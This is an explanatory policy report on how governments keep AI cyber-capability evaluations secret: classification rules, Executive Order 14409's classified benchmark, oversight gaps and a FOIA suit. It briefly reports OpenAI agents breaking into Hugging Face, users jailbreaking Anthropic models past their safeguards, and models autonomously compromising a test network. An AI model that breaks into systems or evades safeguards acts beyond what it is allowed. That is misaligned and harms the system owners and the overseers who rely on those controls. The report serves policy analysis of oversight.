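# Secret Evaluation of Dangerous AI Capabilities Under Public Regulation: How Disclosure Exemptions Are Designed

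## What a capability evaluation reveals, and what the law can keep secret

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. AI companies and governments use these evaluations to learn whether a model can attack computer systems, for example by finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them and moving from machine to machine until it controls a network. The results inform decisions that affect the public, such as whether a company should release a model and with what safeguards. Several jurisdictions now impose transparency duties, which legally require developers to publish documents about their models. But a detailed account of a successful attack can also help an attacker, so lawmakers have created disclosure exemptions, which let a developer or an agency withhold what it would otherwise have to publish or release.

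Suppose a regulator tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The regulator now has a score, a description of the network, the prompts and software tools the testers gave the model, and logs of the model working out the break-in. It has to decide what to publish. Companies with similar networks want to know how worried to be, and legislators want to know whether the regulator judged the model correctly. But attackers may be able to use the logs as instructions, and if other developers obtain the test, they can train their models on it, after which it measures very little.

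### Recent results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, faced much the same choice in late 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network (a "cyber range") whose designers had planted no route of attack. Each model started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the network's research division. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had predicted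 that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that should have been accessible only after further attacks. The result is good evidence that the models can find and exploit a path through a hardened network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence of how they would fare against a company with an alert security team.

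Other tests use real products instead of simulations. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular had models attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated easy, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category. Irregular works closely with OpenAI, so it is not a disinterested source. When a model succeeds against a real product, the tester can be left with a working attack on something people use.

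The third case concerns government systems and shows how little outsiders may learn. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had told a Senate hearing that the company's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official made a weaker claim to Finley, that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The two accounts are incompatible, and the public cannot tell which is right because both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Anthropic declined to comment.

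### The parts of an evaluation

A capability evaluation involves several kinds of information, starting with the test tasks and the threshold, which is the level of capability at which a special rule applies to a model. Testers use prompts, tools and the removal of safeguards to bring out the model's full capability, a process they call elicitation. The test produces scores, transcripts (step-by-step records of what the model did) and sometimes previously unknown vulnerabilities. The evaluation ends with a verdict on whether the model crossed the threshold and, if it did, a set of required safeguards.

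The table gives a judgement of what each of five readers would gain if the regulator released one item on its own, soon after the test.

| Item | Attacker | Rival state | Developer training to the test | Defender | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Little | Some idea of what worries the government | A line to stay just below | A sense of which attacks to plan for | The rule itself, open to argument |
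| Test tasks | Practice material | A ready-made test for its own models | The exam paper | Exercises for its own network | A way to judge whether the test measures anything relevant |
| Elicitation method | A recipe for getting more out of a model | The same recipe, with more money to apply it | Knowledge of how hard the testers push | Better tests of its own | A check on whether the testers tried hard enough |
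| Scores | A hint of which model to misuse | A measure of the gap between its models and the leaders | A number to aim at | Grounds for deciding how fast to act | Evidence for or against the verdict |
| Transcripts | Working attack steps | The same steps, and training material | Worked answers | Traces to look for in its own logs | The fullest check on the scores |
| New vulnerabilities | A way into systems in use, until someone patches them | The same, with espionage in mind | Little | The flaw to fix | Little before the patch; afterwards, proof of what the model found |
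| Verdict | Little beyond the score | Confirmation that a model is worth stealing | Whether its current approach passes | A warning | A decision for which officials must answer |
| Required safeguards | In detail, a list of obstacles to get round | In detail, weak points to probe | The standard to meet | Knowledge of what protection to expect | A way to see whether the response fits the risk |

New vulnerabilities are the clearest candidates for secrecy, but only until they are fixed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee that researchers at UC Berkeley found 15 zero-days in open-source software in 2025, using models that are now well behind the most capable ones. The software's maker needs the details of such findings immediately, but others can receive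 them later.

Test tasks need protection for a different reason. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI developers, describes contamination, in which a model scores above its real ability because it saw the questions or their solutions in training. Keeping the tasks secret guards against contamination but not against saturation, where models become so good that they all score near the top. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. Extra training would help less on a secret benchmark, but a sufficiently capable model would still score near the top.

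A regulator can apply different disclosure rules to different parts of elicitation. The exact prompts and attack software may be worth hiding. The number of attempts, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards are much less useful to an attacker, and readers need them to interpret a score. When AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it disclosed that it had capped each run at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and that performance was still rising at the cap, so readers can tell that the score is a lower bound. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers elicit in such different ways that their results are hard to compare, which is another reason to publish at least those three details.

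Large developers already publish their capability thresholds. In the Frontier Model Forum's compilation, OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human involvement. Amazon's threshold concerns material help to a moderately skilled person. This wording doesn't help an attacker, but it leaves much to judgement because nobody has defined "significant" or "material" help. A numerical cut-off on a particular test is more informative but easier to game, because a developer who knows it can aim just below it. A regulator could therefore publish the threshold in words and withhold the number, and citizens would still know what the rule is for.

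The items differ enough that a regulator can decide on secrecy one item at a time. Withholding the whole evaluation would hide the verdict merely because it is in the same file as the transcripts, even though publishing the verdict would help citizens a good deal and attackers little.

### Arguments over publication

The most practical argument for publishing is that defenders act on what they read. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take offline any old systems they cannot patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He conceded that none of the advice was new and only the urgency had changed. This supports publishing fairly limited information,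 because a score and a description of the network are enough to convey urgency and a transcript would add little.

Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, argued that the hacking ability of the 2026 models continued a trend visible for nearly two years, and that if the models surprised policymakers and the public, too little information had been reaching them. He mainly proposed strengthening existing voluntary channels between companies and government, as one would expect from an industry body. Someone who accepts his diagnosis could still favor a legal duty to publish.

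Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Readers know about the misconfigured router in Zero Energy because Britain's AISI disclosed it, and they can give the result less weight. Mathur's article calls the Zero Energy network "weakly defended", which describes an older AISI range, and readers can check this against AISI's own account. Nobody outside government can check Senator Warner's claim about Mythos this way.

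The dangerous rows of the table give one argument against publishing. Another is that a hostile state can learn from a high score which model to steal or imitate. Meserole warned of adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one without permission and so acquires much of its ability without its safeguards. Publication could also reduce cooperation where testing is voluntary, because a developer who cannot predict what an agency will later release may hand over less. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when sensitive information that companies volunteer "may be subject to public disclosure". This concern carries less weight when a regulator can compel testing, since it has less need to promise secrecy in return for cooperation than an agency that relies on goodwill.

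How long secrecy remains useful depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. These are models whose developers release the trained parameters, so anyone can run them and strip out their safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten. AISI cautioned that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. If the gap stays near this size, hiding a capability's existence gives defenders months, perhaps a year. Hiding the tasks of a test still in use may be worthwhile for longer, and secrecy about an unpatched flaw follows a separate timetable.

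### Three legal grounds for withholding

A regulator that has decided to withhold an item still needs a legal basis. The United States has three main ones, which protect different interests.

Classification is the strictest form of legal secrecy. The government marks information as harmful to national security if released, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may then see it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies may withhold material that is in fact properly classified, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1*.

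Restricted but unclassified information is a tier below classified information, and a particular law or regulation keeps it from the public. Aviation security programmes and parts of nuclear plant security plans are long-standing examples. People without a security clearance can often receive such material if their work requires it, so this tier suits details that thousands of network operators need. Officials cannot create a category of restricted information on their own, because it must rest on existing legal authority, and those authorities are scattered. A presidential order described in ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data* told agency heads to catalogue the regulations that govern access to their unclassified data. Whether a cyber evaluation of a commercial model fits any of these categories depends on the wording of the relevant rule.

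Trade secrecy protects a company's interest in information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's elicitation software could easily qualify, and so could a private testing company's tasks. The test does not consider how dangerous the information is, so a harmless but valuable prompt may be a trade secret, and an alarming score is not one if the developer has already advertised it. Federal testing of AI models accommodates this interest. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms when developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models.

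A single evaluation can involve several kinds of protected information. For example, a government laboratory might run classified tasks on a company's model, using the company's own tools, and find a flaw in a power station's control software. The tasks, the tools and the flaw may each have a different legal protection, and a different person may be entitled to lift each one.

### Executive Order 13526

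The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification. Section 1.1 allows information to be classified only if four conditions hold. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for", or under the control of, the US government. It must fall into one of the categories in section 1.4, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructures. Finally, the official must judge that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

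The categories in Executive Order 13526 would cover much of what a cyber evaluation produces, but the condition about government ownership and control matters most for AI regulation. A company that tests its own model with its own staff and money holds results that the government did not commission and does not own or control. Those results are not classified merely because they are dangerous, and no official can classify them on that ground alone. Nuclear weapons information is the well-known exception. It is secret from the moment it is created under the Atomic Energy Act, whose requirements the order expressly leaves in place. The order has no corresponding rule for AI.

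A company can keep its results secret even if the government cannot classify them, unless a transparency duty applies. But the government can classify the results of a test that an agency runs or pays for, even though the model is private property. A copy of the company's own report in an agency's files is a harder case. That copy is arguably under government control, but it would be a stretch to conclude that classifying it also restricts what the company can do with its original.

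Under section 1.3(e), government contractors, unlike other companies, must protect any information they originate and believe needs classification, and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. This could matter to several large developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Department of War signed agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks. The agency must still find that the four conditions hold, and work that a contractor does entirely on its own account seems to fail the second.

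Officials must also set an end date. Under section 1.5, they choose a date or event for declassification based on how long the information will stay sensitive. If they cannot determine an earlier one, the default is ten years from the decision, which they may extend to up to 25. Ten years is very long for an evaluation of a model that open-weight systems may match within a year. An event would usually be a better choice. For example, details of a vulnerability could be declassified when a patch is released, and a test's tasks when the test is retired.

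Under Section 1.7, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. A US agency that made AISI's mistake with the router could not lawfully classify its report to hide the mistake, or to spare a favoured developer an awkward comparison. But an embarrassing fact may also be sensitive, and an outsider who cannot see the document will struggle to prove which reason led the official to classify it.

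The Obama administration's order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. Where the secret part is small, an agency should move it into a classified addendum whenever practicable. A regulator could therefore put transcripts and vulnerabilities in an addendum and leave the verdict in an open document. But section 1.7(e) allows an agency to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone and that itself meets the standard for classification. For example, an agency might keep its numerical threshold secret but publish scores and verdicts. If a model scoring 41% falls below the threshold and one scoring 46% crosses it, any reader can tell that the threshold lies between those scores. With enough models, readers could work it out almost exactly. An agency that decides item by item therefore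 also needs to check what the published items reveal together.

Executive Order 13526 was still in force in the second half of 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the federal government, treated it as the governing text when it issued new appeal procedures that August (*Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*, 2026). But ExecutiveGov reported that in an October memo Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg complained of "incorrect classifications" that trap data where people cannot use it, and that an Air Force notice two months earlier had cited frequent overclassification. A member of the public who thinks an agency is keeping something secret without good reason can request a declassification review and eventually appeal to an interagency panel. ISOO put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals,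 over half of which were there because an agency had missed its own deadline to respond.

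## The United States' classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409

Before June 2026, the US government tested commercial AI models under agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, access to their major models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other leading developers or provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the leading role to the NSA and classified the test itself. During drafting, a mandatory 90-day review had been reduced to a voluntary 30-day one, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

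### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, including a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 3, which covers AI models before their release, gave three departments 60 days to build a benchmark and a voluntary framework for using it. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which protects civilian federal networks). They had to consult NIST but did not have to share control with it.

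Section 3(a) requires the departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures advanced cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capability counts, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but had weak cyber capabilities would fall outside the definition.

The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. NIST is not on this second list. It is unclear which determination the clause means. The phrase follows a reference to setting the threshold, so on a literal reading the Director sets the threshold and the order doesn't name who applies it. Commentators have mostly assumed that the Director also decides on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray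 and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both read the clause that way.

Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer could receive a full score report or just a yes or no. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) warned that, because the process is classified, a developer's staff may need security clearances to learn even their own model's result.

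Under section 3(b), the voluntary framework should let developers ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive it before everyone else. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 November, the government could have it from 2 October. The order does not specify how long after the banks' access the general release should come, and it does not require anyone to delay if the government finds something alarming. It leaves the detailed terms of the developer's confidentiality and other protections to the framework.

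The order says early access for trusted partners should "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing those partners. An earlier clause on federal cyber defence mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models, which suggests who the drafters had in mind. The order has no procedure for settling disagreements between a developer and the government about a partner.

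Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

### The export controls on Anthropic

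The government used one of those other powers ten days later. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. Fable is a version of Mythos with reduced capabilities in areas such as cyber and biology. The ban applied to users abroad and to Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including its trusted partners.

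Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could "jailbreak" the models, getting past their safeguards to reach the cyber capabilities that Anthropic had restricted. Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence services would use them. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply specific trusted partners and their foreign employees, citing "progress" on safeguards. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, the public version. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, approves of the whole episode, but its account is useful for the dates and the legal basis.

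The classified benchmark played no part in this, as officials were still building it. But the episode bears on how voluntary the framework is. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration had in effect taken a model off the market by letter. Outsiders know the letter's wording only from a version that reportedly leaked. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension would affect companies' willingness to comply. Developers might volunteer more readily, to stay on good terms with the government. They might also become more careful about what they show officials, since evidence of a dangerous capability could prompt another such letter.

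### The framework is finished and withheld

The administration met its deadline of 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, an official would not say how the government would disclose results, which metrics it would use or when the tests would start. The companies and the government were still working out these details.

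On 4 August the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and only participating companies would see the details. Uninvited companies did not know what was in it, and allied governments could not tell whether they might qualify as trusted partners.

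The public knows about the framework's contents only through leaks. It reportedly covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the briefing, that the last two conditions were not clearly defined. Companies would submit models close to launch, and a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, would review them. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited access for the developer's own employees. Semafor, citing Politico, reported that people familiar with the plan said it exempted cheaper models.

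Open-weight models appear to be excluded from the framework. The White House told leading developers so in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, although Axios' sources said only that open-source models had come up in the discussions. If they are excluded, the framework is narrower than the order, because Section 3(a) defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capability alone. An open-weight model could then cross the classified threshold and still fall outside the review.

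Excluding open-weight models would be a strange gap from a security standpoint. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, as Britain's AISI estimated, they will soon reach today's threshold. One practical reason for the exclusion may be that many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are unlikely to submit them to the NSA, though this doesn't explain leaving out American ones.

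The order requires much less secrecy than the White House has practised. Section 3 uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process. The order neither makes the framework secret nor requires anyone to publish it.

| Item | What the order provides | What the administration did in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and threshold | Classified | Withheld them |
| Result for a particular model | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Would not say how it would disclose results |
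| Terms of the voluntary framework | No rule on secrecy or publication | Showed them only to selected companies |
| Trusted partners | Joint selection, with no criteria | Did not name them |

The administration has a clear legal basis for withholding the benchmark. The NSA produces it, so it meets the ownership condition in the classification rules, and an official could easily describe the harm from releasing the tasks. Parts of the framework might also qualify for classification, but its timetable and eligibility rules would be hard to fit under any of the permitted categories. The White House seems to have kept the framework private by choice. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain it.

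The decision drew criticism from several sides. Tucker (2026) reported that week, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that lawmakers had attacked an "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made the opposite complaint, of a "de facto licensing regime". In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, including Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a left-wing consumer group. These two groups disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so their agreement here is some evidence that the objection to secrecy doesn't depend on wanting stricter rules.

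It was also unclear whether anyone was using the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He did not confirm that any company had provided an unreleased model, ExecutiveGov reported.

### The White House Accord and the position in December

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The Accord is broader than the benchmark because its controls cover biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. But it has no legal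 force or penalties, and it does not name the auditors or assign any federal agency to supervise them, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). It too is headed by an intelligence official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

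The Force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates with them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. CNA lists no date for publishing the review framework.

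The order of the milestones is awkward because companies hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. The signatories also had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which drew on reporting by Semafor.

Even if the companies meet every date, the Accord will not provide a check on the NSA. The auditors examine a company's controls and give their reports to its board. They do not assess whether the classified threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applied it correctly to a model. The Accord also does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

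One release from the same week shows that the agencies can disclose a conclusion while keeping the details secret. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA stated that recent discoveries by US AI companies affected some of the cryptography now in use, but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the cryptographic systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. A bank cannot check this assessment, but it learns that it should speed up its upgrades and need not shut anything down immediately. The agencies could publish a similar conclusion for each covered frontier model without releasing any test tasks.

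### The case for secrecy

There are two main arguments for classifying the benchmark. The first is that developers could train to a published test or aim just below a published threshold. They would have a motive, since the developer of a covered model faces probing questions about its design and training, and perhaps a month's delay. The second is that the test may reveal what the government can do. Hickok, who opposes the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. If the NSA built its tasks from techniques that its own hackers use, publishing the tasks would reveal those techniques. Publishing the threshold could also suggest what level of attack the government thinks it can no longer handle.

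The argument about training is weaker than it first appears, because the developers with the strongest motive to game the test are the ones taking it. If the NSA tells a company its score, the company can submit one version after another and learn roughly where the threshold is without seeing a task. The NSA could limit this by returning only a verdict and changing the tasks often, but honest developers would then learn less about what is wrong with their models. The argument about state capabilities doesn't have this problem and seems to me the better reason for secrecy.

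Neither argument extends easily to the framework. The Next Web suggests that publishing the rules would tell sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it does not, but notes that the administration has not made this case publicly. It also points out that an attacker learns very little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. Some eligibility rules might be more sensitive. For instance, if the government exempts cheap models, a hostile group might look for a cheap model that is good at hacking. But the press has already reported this exemption, so secrecy now mainly prevents people from checking whether the reporting is accurate.

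Semafor's commentary defends the White House on different grounds, arguing that the science of AI safety is too immature for the government to have much to hide yet. It argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on coming capabilities, which it would naturally keep private. This is a plausible description of what the NSA wants but a less convincing argument for secrecy, because an immature test is more likely to contain mistakes that outside experts could find.

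### Objections to the arrangement

Outsiders cannot read the criteria, which makes them difficult to follow or contest. Developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria skip the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She compares this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a crash-test protocol does not help anyone defeat a country's defences. But it is a good argument against withholding the framework, whose closest equivalent is the procedure for submitting a car for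 testing.

The order does not exempt the framework from freedom of information requests, and a court may still order its release, so Hickok goes too far when she writes that nobody can use such requests. She is right that the order fits a wider pattern, as the administration reportedly also asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments.

A separate objection, made by the Federation of American Scientists, is that if one agency both writes and applies the standard, nobody outside can notice that the standard is poor. This criticism would hold even if the NSA had no stake in the results, but the agency also uses these models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that parts of the agency had lost a model they had been using. An agency that wants the best hacking tools for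 itself may be tempted to set a low threshold, since more designations mean more early access, or it may prefer to keep quiet about a capability that it hopes to exploit.

There is no public evidence that either has happened. The consultation requirements may provide some restraint, and the reported use of a mixed group of reviewers would also help. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, would go further and put oversight in a civilian agency.

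The coalition's letter to the White House emphasised competition. A company that attended the August briefing can plan its launches around the review, while a smaller rival has to guess. Early access to the strongest models is also valuable, so an unexplained choice of trusted partners can favour some security firms or banks over others. The effect on open-weight developers is harder to predict. They benefit from avoiding the cost of a review, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. These market effects are predictions, and nobody has measured them yet. But the large developers already have an information advantage, which the government could remove by publishing the rules.

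The last objection is that a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a review tied to release would come late or not happen. The America First Policy Institute calls this the undisclosed-models loophole and estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the most capable public models. Its example is OpenAI's o3, which was announced in December 2024 and released four months later. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model.

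The order only partly covers models that are not yet near release. Developers may ask about models "under development", but they do not have to, and the order defines the access period by a planned release. If Nolan's sources are right, developers were also told to submit models close to launch, which widens the gap. The June export controls had a similar gap because they named only two models. Some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month without any controls.

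An unreleased model can also do harm. Unreleased OpenAI models were involved when the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Thieves could steal such a model, or an employee could misuse it. The reported limits on staff access during the 30-day review would reduce these risks only for models that developers have already decided to release.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

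The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of War appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors, to separate the people who check the standard from the people who apply it. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are research organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor. Several have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies building the benchmark, and they have secure facilities. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

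Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use. The assessors would be cleared outsiders, people outside the deciding agency who may see withheld material to check it. The public would still not see the tasks or the threshold, but these experts would review the NSA's judgement.

The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. Time may be the harder constraint, because the government has at most 30 days with a model and the extra assessor would have to repeat the tests within that period. The centres could instead review the benchmark itself between models and repeat only a sample of the individual assessments.

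A larger weakness is that the centres are independent of developers but not of the government. The Department of War sponsors several of them, and the NSA belongs to that department. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the threshold is wrong. Reporting to a congressional committee as well as to the NSA would reduce this pressure, though the proposal does not depend on it.

The Federation's second remedy has smaller drawbacks. NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs. A regional electricity company could then see whether it qualifies and what security it needs. Published criteria would give attackers some idea of which organisations hold powerful models, but attackers can guess most of these already. Officials would lose some discretion, and applicants would learn to tailor their applications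 to the criteria. Both drawbacks seem acceptable in exchange for being able to tell whether the government chose a partner on merit.

The America First Policy Institute instead proposes three ways to address the loophole. The mildest is to interpret the existing framework so that companies give the government access to any model, at any stage of development, as soon as it matches or exceeds their best existing one. The strictest would have the president require large companies to submit such models. The middle option would have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their undisclosed models can do, how much computing power they use to run them and what vulnerabilities they have found. The Institute concedes that these reports would inform the government but give it less opportunity to use the models for defence.

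The mildest option keeps the order's main weakness, since a company can still decline. Compulsory submission would solve that, but section 3 cannot authorize it, so the president would need another legal basis. Compulsory submission would also give the government many more sensitive models. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating model details in federal systems creates a target for attackers, and this risk grows with each model the government holds. Reporting avoids some of this risk because the models stay with their developers, although a monthly list of every leading company's unreleased capabilities and vulnerabilities would still be valuable to attackers.

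The Institute's trigger also conflicts with the benchmark's secrecy. The Institute wants a company to disclose a model once the model reaches the company's best level on the classified tests. To comply, the company would need to know its scores often, because developers train new versions constantly. Either the NSA would have to test every promising version, or cleared employees would have to run the classified tests inside the company. The second option would give developers access to tests that the government classified partly to keep them from training to those tests.

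## The lawsuit to obtain the unpublished review framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an agency refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must justify the refusal to a judge. On 7 August 2026, three days after the White House went over the framework with selected companies, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested a copy under FOIA. Its lawsuit, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, is before the federal district court in Washington, DC.

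### The requests and the first replies

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) seeks six categories of records. Three cover the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority. The other three cover the participation terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order called for. The group sent the same letter to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the June export controls on Anthropic.

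Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond. A requester with a "compelling need" can ask for expedited processing, and the agency must decide on that request within ten calendar days. The group's lawyer describes the replies in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026). On the tenth day, ONCD wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". OSTP wrote that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, so she pasted the text into an email. Commerce and the Treasury had not acknowledged the request by 1 September, when the group sued.

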